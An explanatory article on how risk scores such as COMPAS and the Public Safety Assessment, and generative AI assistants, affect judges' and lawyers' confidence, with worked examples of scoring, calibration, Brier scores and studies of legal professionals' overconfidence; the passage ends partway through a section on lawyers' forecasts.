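# Judges' and lawyers' confidence in their decisions when an algorithm gives advice

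## Risk scores and AI assistants in court

Courts increasingly give judges *decision aids*, tools that supply a score, a recommendation or a draft finding to a person who still makes the decision. The best-studied kind is the *risk score*, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, often given as a category. Judges and lawyers have also begun to use generative AI systems, which write text in reply to a question. Either kind of aid can change what a judge decides. It can also change the judge's *decision confidence*, meaning how likely the judge thinks the decision is to be correct. A judge with a score on file may feel surer without being right more often. Whether any extra confidence is justified depends first on what the aid gives the judge and how good it is.

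### Where judges meet a score

US judges use risk scores mainly when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what conditions, and when sentencing someone who has been convicted. Parole boards use them when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used the scores at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did.

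The most famous instrument is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now equivant, created in 1998 to help plan the rehabilitation of offenders. Courts later began using it in their own decisions. It has separate scales for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending, and a judge sees the defendant's score from 1 to 10. The judge does not see the formula, which is a trade secret. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may still consider the scores if warnings come with them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum.

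Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in pretrial release decisions. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to forecast three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. The judge sees a score from 1 to 6 for each of the first two and a yes-or-no "violence flag" for the third. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), the rules for courts that adopt the tool, prohibit merging the three results into one number. They also require every report to list the answers on all nine factors, so a judge who doubts a score can check what produced it. According to the same organization's *How the PSA Works*, each local system must write a "Release Conditions Matrix", a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, before the scores can lead to a recommendation. The recommendation therefore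 depends on local policy as well as statistics.

Virginia's risk instrument for nonviolent felonies shows the judge much less. According to Stevenson and Doleac, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a set of worksheets after conviction. The cover sheet shows the sentence range recommended by the state's voluntary guidelines, with a checkbox beneath it labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick means that the defendant scored below the low-risk cutoff, and it widens the guidelines to include probation, or a short jail term where they would otherwise call for prison. The exact score is on the pages behind the cover sheet, and it only ranks defendants against one another. As in most jurisdictions, the worksheets don't give the probability that the defendant will reoffend, so any estimate of it is the judge's own.

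Virginia uses a second instrument for sex offenders, which can raise the top of the recommended sentencing range but leaves the bottom and midpoint unchanged. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the top rises by 50 percent for a score of 28 to 33, by 100 percent for 34 to 43, and by 300 percent for 44 or more.

Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other advanced machine-learning instrument in real use in criminal risk assessment. Other tools in the field use older and much simpler arithmetic.

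### From a criminal record to a category

Almost all of these instruments are weighted checklists. Each fact about the defendant earns points, and the sum of the points is the score. Developers derive the points from records of past cases. For the PSA, they used logistic regression to calculate an odds ratio for each factor, which is how many times higher the odds of an outcome, such as a new arrest, are for people with that factor than for otherwise similar people without it. In a fact sheet on the tool, Stanford Law School (2019) quotes the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp, who explains that the developers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier and the tool more general.

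Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing from last year, and no court has ever sentenced him to jail. The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him this total for the risk of a new arrest:

| Factor | This defendant | Points | Maximum |
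|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | 0 | 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years | One | 1 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **13** |

A conversion table then turns the total into the score on the judge's report. Seven or eight points convert to a 5 out of 6. For failure to appear, the same man has four points (one for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing), which convert to a 4. He has two points for violence, below the four required for a flag. The judge's report therefore shows a 4, a 5 and no violence flag.

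Small changes in the file can change these results. If the man were 23, he would lose the two points for youth, and his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 4. If prosecutors had dropped the pending charge before this arrest, it would be 3. That charge adds more points than any one kind of past conviction, even though it is only an accusation. If the police had arrested him for a violent offense, two more points would have triggered the violence flag. Other changes don't affect the final score. Without the pending charge, he would have three points for failure to appear instead of four, but both totals convert to a score of 4.

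Someone also has to decide where a risk category begins, and statistics cannot determine that choice. Virginia's legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders bound for jail or prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the original cutoff to select 25 percent of them, not because risk had been found to turn from low to high at that score. Two years after the statewide launch, the commission moved the cutoff by three points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that lowering any threshold for "high risk" catches more future offenders but also labels more people who would not have offended, and that the choice between those errors is a matter of values.

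### How well the scores predict

The obvious measure of a forecasting tool is the share of its predictions that come true, but this can mislead badly. If fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a tool that predicts "no reoffense" for everybody is right more than 95 percent of the time and useless. Researchers therefore prefer the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which does not depend on where the cutoff lies. Pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the instrument gave the reoffender the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

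AUC = P(reoffender's score is higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect ranking achieves 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the AUCs of risk instruments from earlier systematic reviews. An instrument that predicts reoffending with an AUC of 0.70 ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who doesn't about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Nine sentencing instruments ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the sentencing range narrows to 0.57 to 0.75, which suggests that small samples account for much of the spread. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

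Evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts risk better than older methods, probably because the inputs are few and simple. Stevenson and Doleac cite work by Jung and colleagues (2017) in which a rule with two inputs, age and earlier missed hearings, did nearly as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs.

An AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk. It doesn't show whether a score of 5 means a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, and very few validation studies compare predicted probabilities with what happened. Among Virginia defendants on the margin of imprisonment, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that 14 percent of the lowest-scoring third would face a new felony charge within a year if free, compared with 23 percent of the middle third and 27 percent of the highest. The scores rank the three groups correctly, but roughly three in four people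 in the highest-scoring group would not face such a charge in that time, so a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" is reading too much into the label.

Studies usually measure reoffending by counting rearrests or convictions, which miss unreported crime and vary with local policing. Missed court dates are easier to record accurately, so findings about them deserve more weight.

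### Forecasts and decisions

A judge with a score on file has two forecasts to consider, the instrument's and the judge's own, and then a decision to make that neither forecast settles. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi keep the three apart in a simple notation. Let Y be what eventually happens, such as a rearrest. The instrument's prediction is a function of recorded facts alone:

Ŷ<sub>M</sub> = f(X)

where X stands for age, charges, criminal history and the like. The judge's prediction draws on more:

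Ŷ<sub>H</sub> = g(X, U, ε)

Here U is relevant information that the instrument lacks, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or irrelevant features of the defendant's manner. Together they can make the judge's forecast better or worse than the instrument's, depending on how much there is of each. The last element, D, is the decision whether to release the defendant, set bail or imprison. In sentencing, D also depends on what punishment the crime deserves and whether a sentence will deter others.

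A judge can fully accept a forecast and still depart from the recommendation that comes with it. Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, following a long tradition of sentencing young people more mildly. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such systematic departures as a sign that judges were pursuing other objectives. Pretrial decisions are simpler and closer to forecasts where the law limits judges to considering the risk of flight or rearrest.

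A judge who says "I am sure" may mean sure of a forecast or sure that a sentence is right. Later events can prove a forecast wrong, but they can't prove that four years was the correct sentence. Even forecasts can be only partly tested, because courts see how the people they release behave but never learn what the people they jailed would have done. A judge who detains too many people may therefore go for years without seeing evidence of a mistake.

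### Assistants that write

Unlike a risk score, a generative assistant responds in prose. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a lot of text to produce likely continuations of what the user types. A judge or lawyer can ask it to summarize the file, list precedents with citations, draft an order, or propose a finding on whether a witness's account is coherent. JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges in Pakistan, is one example.

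The PSA always turns the same nine answers into the same three results, and researchers can check those results against thousands of past cases. An assistant's reply can change with the wording of the question, and there is no AUC for its reply to a new legal question. However, a lawyer can check parts of the reply before anyone relies on it, in a way that isn't possible with a forecast. For example, the lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it does not exist or that it held the opposite. This takes time, and it is hard to tell from fluent prose when a check is necessary.

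The assistant also supplies reasons. A judge given a PSA score of 5 still has to explain the decision, whereas a draft finding includes an explanation, and the judge may adopt the finding and its explanation together. Experiments are needed to test whether reading someone else's reasons makes people more confident than they should be. Research on risk scores can't answer this, because a score comes without an argument.

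### Following an aid and departing from it

Four terms describe what people do with advice, but not how confident they are in their decisions. A judge can follow a score despite serious doubts, or reject it without any.

*Reliance* is how far a person's decision follows the aid. In the first randomized field trial of the PSA, with 1,891 cases, judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Some of those judges would have made the same decision without the tool, so the figure overstates its influence. The figure also doesn't measure *trust in the aid*, which is how reliable a person thinks the tool is. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may give an elected or appointed judge political cover if a released offender commits a new crime, which it can do whether or not the judge believes the score.

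An *override* is a decision that departs from what the aid recommends. In the 2025 fiscal year, Virginia assessed 4,225 nonviolent offenders and recommended 49 percent of them for an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, judges gave an alternative to just under half of that group and overrode the recommendation for the rest. Judges don't have to justify this kind of override in writing, because the usual term still counts as agreement with the guidelines and only a sentence outside them requires an explanation.

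*Automation bias* means following an aid's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A judge would commit it by detaining the shoplifter above because he scored 5, even though the court file shows that the "pending" charge was dismissed a month before the arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores in this way, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences shrank over time. Their evidence comes from a few instruments, nearly all in the United States, and does not cover assistants that write.

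*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which someone rejects advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. For example, a judge might agree to supervised release when a pretrial officer proposes it but refuse when the PSA matrix gives the same recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The contrast with Virginia's overrides is suggestive, but prosecutors and checklists give different advice. Overrides alone can't establish algorithm aversion, because a judge who overrides a score may know something about the defendant that the checklist leaves out.

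## What decision confidence is and how to test it

To learn whether a judge is overconfident, a researcher has to measure both how confident the judge is and how often the judge is right. The researcher can measure confidence simply by asking the judge for a percentage after each decision. Accuracy is harder to measure, and how hard depends on the kind of decision.

### Confidence in one decision

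Decision confidence is a probability:

C = P(this decision is correct | what the judge knows)

The bar means "given". Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review of research on how people assess their own thinking, separates this from certainty about the world. A judge who puts the chance that a defendant will miss court at 30 percent has a belief about the defendant. If she then predicts that he will appear, she also has a belief about her own prediction, which should be 70 percent. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, a study of 227 radiologists, uses a simple rule for yes-or-no questions like this one. If b is the probability that a person gives to "yes", confidence in the answer is

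c = max(b, 1 − b)

Confidence in a yes-or-no prediction can't fall below 50 percent, because anyone who thinks the other answer is more likely should give that answer instead. This applies to the prediction, not to the order that follows, since a judge may detain a man with a 30 percent chance of violence without predicting that he will be violent.

The confidence percentage a judge reports may not reflect the probability that the decision is correct. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes mixed results from experiments that compared people's reports with the probability of being correct. Fleming lists influences on confidence that have nothing to do with accuracy, such as how easily related information comes to mind. A judge could therefore feel more confident in a decision based on a tidy file than in one based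 on a messy file with the same evidence.

Several other things are also called confidence, and one hearing can involve them all. Suppose a judge releases the 21-year-old shoplifter who scored 4 out of 6 for failure to appear on the Public Safety Assessment. She trusts the tool because she has read the studies of how well it predicts. After twenty years on the bench, she also thinks she is good at release decisions. But the man has given two addresses and his phone doesn't work, so she puts the chance that he will return at only 60 percent. She writes in her order that the court "is satisfied that the defendant will appear". A neighbor reads in the local paper that the judge consulted an algorithm, and thinks less of the court.

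Only the 60 percent is decision confidence. Her trust in the tool is about its record across thousands of defendants, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses "trust calibration" to mean matching such trust to a model's actual performance. Her belief in her general ability is about her own record over many cases, and it can be accurate even if she is wrong about this man. Published judgments are a poor source for research on confidence because a reader can't tell from the firm wording of the order that she was only 60 percent confident.

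Public confidence in the courts is other people's opinion, separate from judges' and lawyers' confidence in their own decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which people generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise more favorably than judges who relied on AI. An AI assistant may also express confidence in its own answer as a percentage. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) distinguishes that figure from the user's self-confidence, and either can be miscalibrated.

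### Calibration and resolution

A judge is perfectly calibrated if 90 percent of the decisions she holds at 90 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Suppose she makes ten decisions that someone can later check:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| **Mean: 75%** | **10** | **7** | **70%** |

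Her mean confidence is 75 percent and her accuracy is 70 percent, so she is overconfident by five percentage points. Martin calls this difference "net confidence", and a negative value would mean underconfidence. All of her overconfidence comes from the decisions she made with 90 percent confidence. She made the others with 60 percent confidence and was right in 60 percent of them.

Net confidence can hide errors that cancel out. Imagine a second judge who is right 80 percent of the time when she says 90, and 70 percent of the time when she says 60. If she uses the two figures equally often, her net confidence is zero, though she misjudges her accuracy at both levels. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by ignoring the direction of each gap. The researcher sorts decisions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages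 the gaps:

ECE = Σ w<sub>k</sub> |c<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>k</sub>|

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the share of all decisions that fall in bin k, c<sub>k</sub> is the mean confidence in that bin and a<sub>k</sub> is the accuracy. For the ten decisions,

ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

The second judge's ECE is 0.10. This value depends on the number and placement of the bins. If all her decisions were in one bin, her ECE would fall to zero. For this reason, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a different statistic.

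Confidence can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. A judge who got seven of the ten decisions right and said "70 percent" after each would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could tell from her answers which decisions to check again. She would have no *resolution*, which is how well confidence separates correct decisions from mistaken ones. The judge in the table has a little resolution, since her confidence averages 77 percent on the seven decisions she got right and 70 percent on the three she got wrong. According to *The samplr package*, a paper on software for modeling human judgment, research has consistently found that people are more confident on average in correct answers than in incorrect ones, even when the questions are equally hard.

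The *Brier score* takes both calibration and resolution into account. Count each correct decision as 1 and each mistaken one as 0, square the difference between that number and the stated confidence, and average the squares:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>)²

Lower is better. A correct decision at 90 percent adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a mistaken one adds 0.81. At 60 percent the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten decisions therefore give

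(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.205

The score also splits into three parts. With ā for overall accuracy,

Brier score = Σ w<sub>k</sub>(c<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ w<sub>k</sub>(a<sub>k</sub> − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (often called "reliability") | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0² | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × (−0.1)² | 0.010 |
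| Uncertainty | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.210 |
| **Brier score** | **0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210** | **0.205** |

The split is exact when everyone in a bin states the same figure, as here. The uncertainty part is the score of someone who always states the overall rate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, treats this "lazy" forecaster as the one to beat. The judge who always said 70 percent is such a forecaster, so she would score 0.210. The judge in the table is worse calibrated but scores slightly better, because her resolution improves her score more than her miscalibration worsens it.

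Calibration error alone can mislead researchers, as *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) showed with image-recognition systems. Earlier researchers had recommended a method of adjusting the systems' probabilities because it lowered calibration error. On one standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration by more than 90 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from 78 percent to 48 percent and more than doubled the Brier score. A court that persuaded all its judges to say "70 percent" could likewise report better calibration, even though their confidence would no longer help distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones.

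Ten decisions can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to assess a real person's calibration. A perfectly calibrated judge who makes five decisions with 90 percent confidence still has about a 41 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment with lay people, measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. A study that asks each judge a handful of questions can therefore assess the calibration of the group but not of individual judges.

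### Scoring a forecast

The same formulas work for forecasts. The stated chance of an event replaces confidence, and whether the event happened replaces whether the decision was correct. Resolution then measures, for example, how well the forecasts separate defendants who are rearrested from those who aren't.

Overconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent, which psychologists call *over-extremity*. The 300 participants in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* started out this way. They looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was an immature cell of a kind that can indicate cancer. Almost half of their early answers were 10 percent or less, or 90 percent or more, but their answers fell on the right side of 50 percent only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers described the error with a line:

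log-odds of the event = α × log-odds of the forecast + β

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Calibration is perfect when α is 1 and β is 0. These participants began with an α of about 0.28. With that α, a forecast of 90 percent corresponds to a true frequency of only about 65 percent.

A nonzero β means that forecasts are too high or too low across the board, which is different from overconfidence. If a judge who overestimates everybody's risk says 40 percent for defendants whose true risk is 20 percent, she is 60 percent confident that each will stay out of trouble. She will be right 80 percent of the time, so she is too pessimistic about the defendants but underconfident in those predictions.

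Forecasters with equally good scores can also differ in how useful they are in court. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters with identical resolution. The first answers 50 percent in two-thirds of cases, 0 percent in one-sixth and 100 percent in one-sixth. The second answers 21 percent half the time and 79 percent the other half. The first is more useful if intervention is worthwhile above a 25 percent risk, but the second is more useful if the threshold is 50 percent. In a bail hearing, the threshold depends on how a judge weighs wrongful detention against a new crime.

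### Outcomes that detention hides

When a judge detains a defendant, we can't observe the outcome that would test the judge's forecast, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date and has little chance to commit another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes such outcomes as censored, and researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

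Steging and Zbiegień studied 90,732 Pennsylvania bail cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01 percent of the defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because of something extreme such as escape or death. Because these defendants were in jail, their high appearance rate doesn't show that they would have appeared if released. The same problem affects many defendants who were granted bail. Those who had not paid it in full usually stayed in jail, and 99.3 percent of them appeared.

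These gaps can reverse a finding about confidence. Suppose a judge releases 60 defendants. Her confidence that each will return to court averages 90 percent, and 54 do return. She detains another 40, and her confidence that each would have missed court averages 70 percent. Her mean confidence across all 100 forecasts is 82 percent. The court's records don't show how many of the detained defendants would have returned. If all of them would have, only 54 of her forecasts were right and she is overconfident by 28 percentage points. If none would have, 94 were right and she is underconfident by 12 points.

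Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of filling the gap when training a model to predict missed hearings:

- keep the recorded appearances of detained defendants as they are;
- count every detained defendant as someone who would have missed court;
- leave detained defendants out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants whose cases resemble theirs;
- give each detained defendant the outcome of the most similar released defendants.

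Every option rests on an assumption that nobody can verify, and the choice of option changed the predictions more than the type of model did. This choice would matter as much in a test of judges. For example, leaving out detained defendants would test a judge only on people she considered safe enough to release.

Random assignment of cases helps researchers estimate what would have happened if jailed defendants had been released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used a court system in which chance decided whether a defendant got a strict or lenient judge. The people whom lenient judges released gave evidence about similar people whom stricter judges jailed. But some defendants stayed in jail even under the most lenient judge, and for them the researchers could only simulate outcomes under several assumptions.

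### Findings of fact and law

A finding of fact, such as that the defendant signed a contract, is true or false even if no one can prove it. But a trial has usually already used the best evidence available, so there is nothing better to check the finding against. Experimenters can avoid this problem by staging an event or writing a case whose facts they know.

Experimenters also have to make clear whether they are asking how confident a judge is in her verdict or in the defendant's guilt or innocence. A judge who thinks that a defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty should acquit if that leaves a reasonable doubt. She could be 95 percent confident that acquittal is the correct verdict and only 20 percent confident that the defendant is innocent. An experimenter who asks "How sure are you?" won't know which figure she has given.

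The usual way to check a finding of law is review by a higher court. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) examined how well this works at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases there, and a few go to a Grand Chamber of seventeen, the court's final authority. The paper's data on the right to a fair trial contained 5,902 Chamber cases and only 191 Grand Chamber cases. An unreviewed Chamber judgment is binding, but the Grand Chamber might not have agreed with it. The reviewed cases are also not a random sample. Before 2015, the court found a violation in 87 percent of the Chamber cases and 63 percent of the Grand Chamber cases.

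A researcher can avoid some of this by asking for a narrower kind of confidence, such as how likely a judge thinks it is that a higher court would uphold her ruling. This forecast can be checked whenever the higher court decides the case. However, it tests whether the judge can predict the higher court's decision, and that court may be wrong about the law.

### Substitutes for a correct sentence

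Sentencing decisions are even harder to check, so researchers have to use a substitute for the correct answer. One option is the sentence that a court imposed. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study of language models, uses this benchmark. This comparison can show whether a model's sentences are similar to judges' sentences, but it can't test the judge who imposed the sentence, because her own decision is the benchmark.

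Reversal on appeal at least reflects someone else's opinion of the decision. However, few sentences are appealed, and appeal courts generally ask whether a sentence was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was the best one. Right to Equality, a campaign group that questions whether sentencing gets enough scrutiny, estimated that the Crown Court in England and Wales passes 40,000 sentences in six months. People asked for a review of about 2 percent of them, and 0.075 percent, or about 30 sentences, were increased. This does not show that the rest were correct. If they were all counted as correct, a judge who was 90 percent confident in her sentences would look underconfident even if her sentences were bad.

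Researchers can check a sentence against the guideline range in every case, whether or not anyone appeals. But a wide range makes almost any sentence "correct", and sometimes the decision aid changes the range, as Virginia's instrument for sex offenders does. If the usual maximum is ten years and a high score raises it to fifteen, a fourteen-year sentence falls within the range only for an offender with a high score. Introducing the instrument could therefore raise judges' measured accuracy even if no judge changed a sentence.

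Researchers can also ask many judges to sentence the same offender and use the average as a benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from Haifa, did this with 123 retired judges and two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and all the models were closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. The researchers acknowledge that the correct sentence is unknown, but they argue that a model that beats judges on this benchmark is closer to "any plausible ground truth", and that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

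A model that is closer than individual judges to the judges' average is not necessarily closer to the correct sentence. Suppose three judges give four, six and eight years, and a model always gives seven. The judges' average is six, so the model is one year away from it, while the judges are on average one year and four months away. But if the correct sentence was four years, the model is off by three years and the judges by an average of two. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from judge to judge, but it preserves any error they share. Some of the spread may also not be error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a harsher judge may mind releasing a future offender more than jailing someone harmless.

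Medicine uses averages too. Martin's study counts a radiologist as right when she agrees with the average judgment of five experts. But those experts are estimating a fact about a patient's chest that doesn't depend on their opinions. People disagree about whether an average sentence estimates anything beyond the habits of the judges who produced it.

### The argument that calibration does not apply to sentences

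A skeptic could argue that the search for a benchmark is hopeless in principle:

1. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of decisions that are correct.
2. Finding that share requires a way to sort decisions into correct and incorrect that doesn't depend on the judge's own opinion.
3. A sentence is correct only if it is the one right sentence for that offender.
4. Most offenders have no one right sentence, because the law allows a range and reasonable judges weigh retribution, deterrence and mercy differently.
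5. Therefore a judge's confidence in her sentences has no share of correct decisions to match.

The claim that there is no one right sentence is part of an old dispute about law. As Steging and Zbiegień recount in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, legal realists argued that rules often fail to determine a single result, and Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer, which proper interpretation can in principle find. If Dworkin's view extends to the length of a prison term, the skeptic's fourth premise is false. But that helps less than it seems to, because a researcher still can't look up the right answer.

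Disagreement between judges allows a limited test of their confidence, even when nobody knows the right sentence. Suppose two judges read the same file, one gives two years and the other six, and each is 90 percent sure that hers is the one right sentence. At most one of them is correct, so their average accuracy is at most 50 percent and they are overconfident by at least 40 points on average. If there is no single right sentence, both judges are confident in something false.

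A judge can avoid this result by making a weaker claim. If she is 90 percent sure only that her sentence is a reasonable one, both judges can be right and the skeptic's third premise no longer applies. Researchers can then test her confidence, but only if someone other than the judge decides what is reasonable, so the test again depends on appeal courts, guidelines and averages.

It is more useful to test the beliefs behind a prison sentence than the sentence itself. Suppose a judge sentences a man to four years in prison for fraud. She believes that his victims lost more than $100,000, that the guidelines recommend three to five years, and that he would probably commit another fraud on probation. An auditor can establish the loss, and a clerk can recheck the guideline range. Because the man is in prison, no one can observe what he would have done on probation, but researchers can score the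 judge's forecasts about offenders to whom she does give probation. Her confidence in each of these beliefs can be too high or too low in the ordinary sense.

The remaining part is the judge's view that four years is the right response to this loss and this risk. If she is 90 percent sure of it, researchers cannot use outcomes to show that she should have been only 70 percent sure. But they can test whether adding a risk score to the file changes her confidence and, if it does, whether her forecasts also become more accurate.

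## How well judges and lawyers gauge their own accuracy unaided

There is little evidence on how well judges gauge their own accuracy without a risk score, partly because judges in the best-known surveys rated themselves against their colleagues rather than estimating how likely they were to be right.

Psychologists call an inflated view of one's own rank *overplacement*, and it and overconfidence can each occur without the other. Suppose appeal courts overturn 10 percent of one judge's rulings and 5 percent of a typical colleague's. If she believes that her rate is 10 percent and her colleague's is 20, she overplaces herself but judges her own accuracy correctly. If she believes that her rate is 2 percent and her colleague's is 1, she is overconfident but correctly ranks herself below her colleague.

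### How judges rank themselves

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle pretrial matters and smaller cases in the federal trial courts, for five common errors of judgment. For one question, quoted in Guthrie's *Misjudging* (2007), the researchers told the judges that higher courts rarely overturn magistrate judges. They then asked the judges to imagine all the magistrate judges "currently in this room" ranked by career reversal rate, and to say which quarter of the ranking they would be in. Of the 155 who answered, 56.1 percent put themselves in the quarter with the lowest rates and 31.6 percent in the next. Thus 87.7 percent believed they had a lower reversal rate than at least half the room.

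In 2008 the same three researchers put similar questions to administrative law judges, who decide disputes involving government agencies, at a conference in New York City. Thirty-six of them rated their own skills against those of the other judges attending:

| Skill | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a witness's credibility | 25% | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| Facilitating settlements | 31% | 56% | 8% | 6% |
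| Avoiding racial bias in decisions | 50% | 47% | 3% | 0% |

Only half of a group can be in its top half, so some of these judges overrated themselves. Judges with more years on the bench were no more modest in their ratings than the others.

Even so, the judges may have had good grounds for their answers. Ties could explain much of the result on reversals. If higher courts have never overturned 60 out of 100 judges, all 60 share the lowest reversal rate and can truthfully put themselves in the lowest quarter. The researchers compared the judges' answers with one another, not with their records, so they can't rule this out.

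Ratings of skill have a different weakness. Don Moore and Deborah Small argued in 2007 that flattering self-ratings are often reasonable, because people know little about how others perform. Suppose half the judges in a group are good at assessing witnesses and have a 5 percent chance each year of learning that they believed a liar, while the other half have a 35 percent chance. After a year, 80 percent of the group will not have learned of any such mistake. Each of those judges has a 59 percent chance of being in the better half, and so can reasonably place themselves there.

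Judges' opinions of themselves can also be checked by asking the lawyers who appear before them. Guthrie describes a 1994 study in which Theodore Eisenberg asked bankruptcy judges and lawyers how quickly the judges in their districts ruled on fee applications. Of the judges, 77.6 percent said they ruled on interim applications at the hearing, while 45.5 percent of the lawyers said the judges did so. The judges' account was more flattering, but the lawyers may have remembered slow rulings best because they were waiting for their fees.

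None of these surveys tested whether judges notice their own mistakes. Guthrie's team came closer when they gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles devised by Shane Frederick. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The judges solved an average of 1.23 of the three puzzles. Studies usually find that people are more confident when they are right, but the judges who gave the tempting wrong answers tended to think the puzzles were easier than the judges who solved them did. However, Frederick designed the puzzles to mislead, and an ordinary court case may not be misleading in the same way.

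### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Lawyers often forecast how a case will end, and the result shows whether they were right. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving "this outcome or something better". After the case ended, the researchers interviewed the lawyer by telephone and compared the result with the goal. They did this for 481 lawyers from 44 states, 70 percent of them in civil cases.

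On average, the lawyers were 64 percent confident of achieving their goals, but 57 percent did, so as a group they were overconfident by about seven percentage points. The errors were larger at both ends of the scale. The 65 lawyers who gave figures of 45 percent or less averaged 27 percent, yet 48 percent of them succeeded. Lawyers who gave figures from 46 to 65 percent were well calibrated, and those who gave higher figures were overconfident. UCI News reports in *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* that those who were 86 to 100 percent confident succeeded only 70 percent of the time.

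The surest lawyers won more often than the least sure, so the lawyers' confidence had some resolution. But from the least confident group to the most confident, confidence rose by at least 59 percentage points, while the success rate rose by only 22. The lawyers' forecasts were too extreme, as were the lay people's judgments of blood cell images.

Overconfidence also varied with the client:

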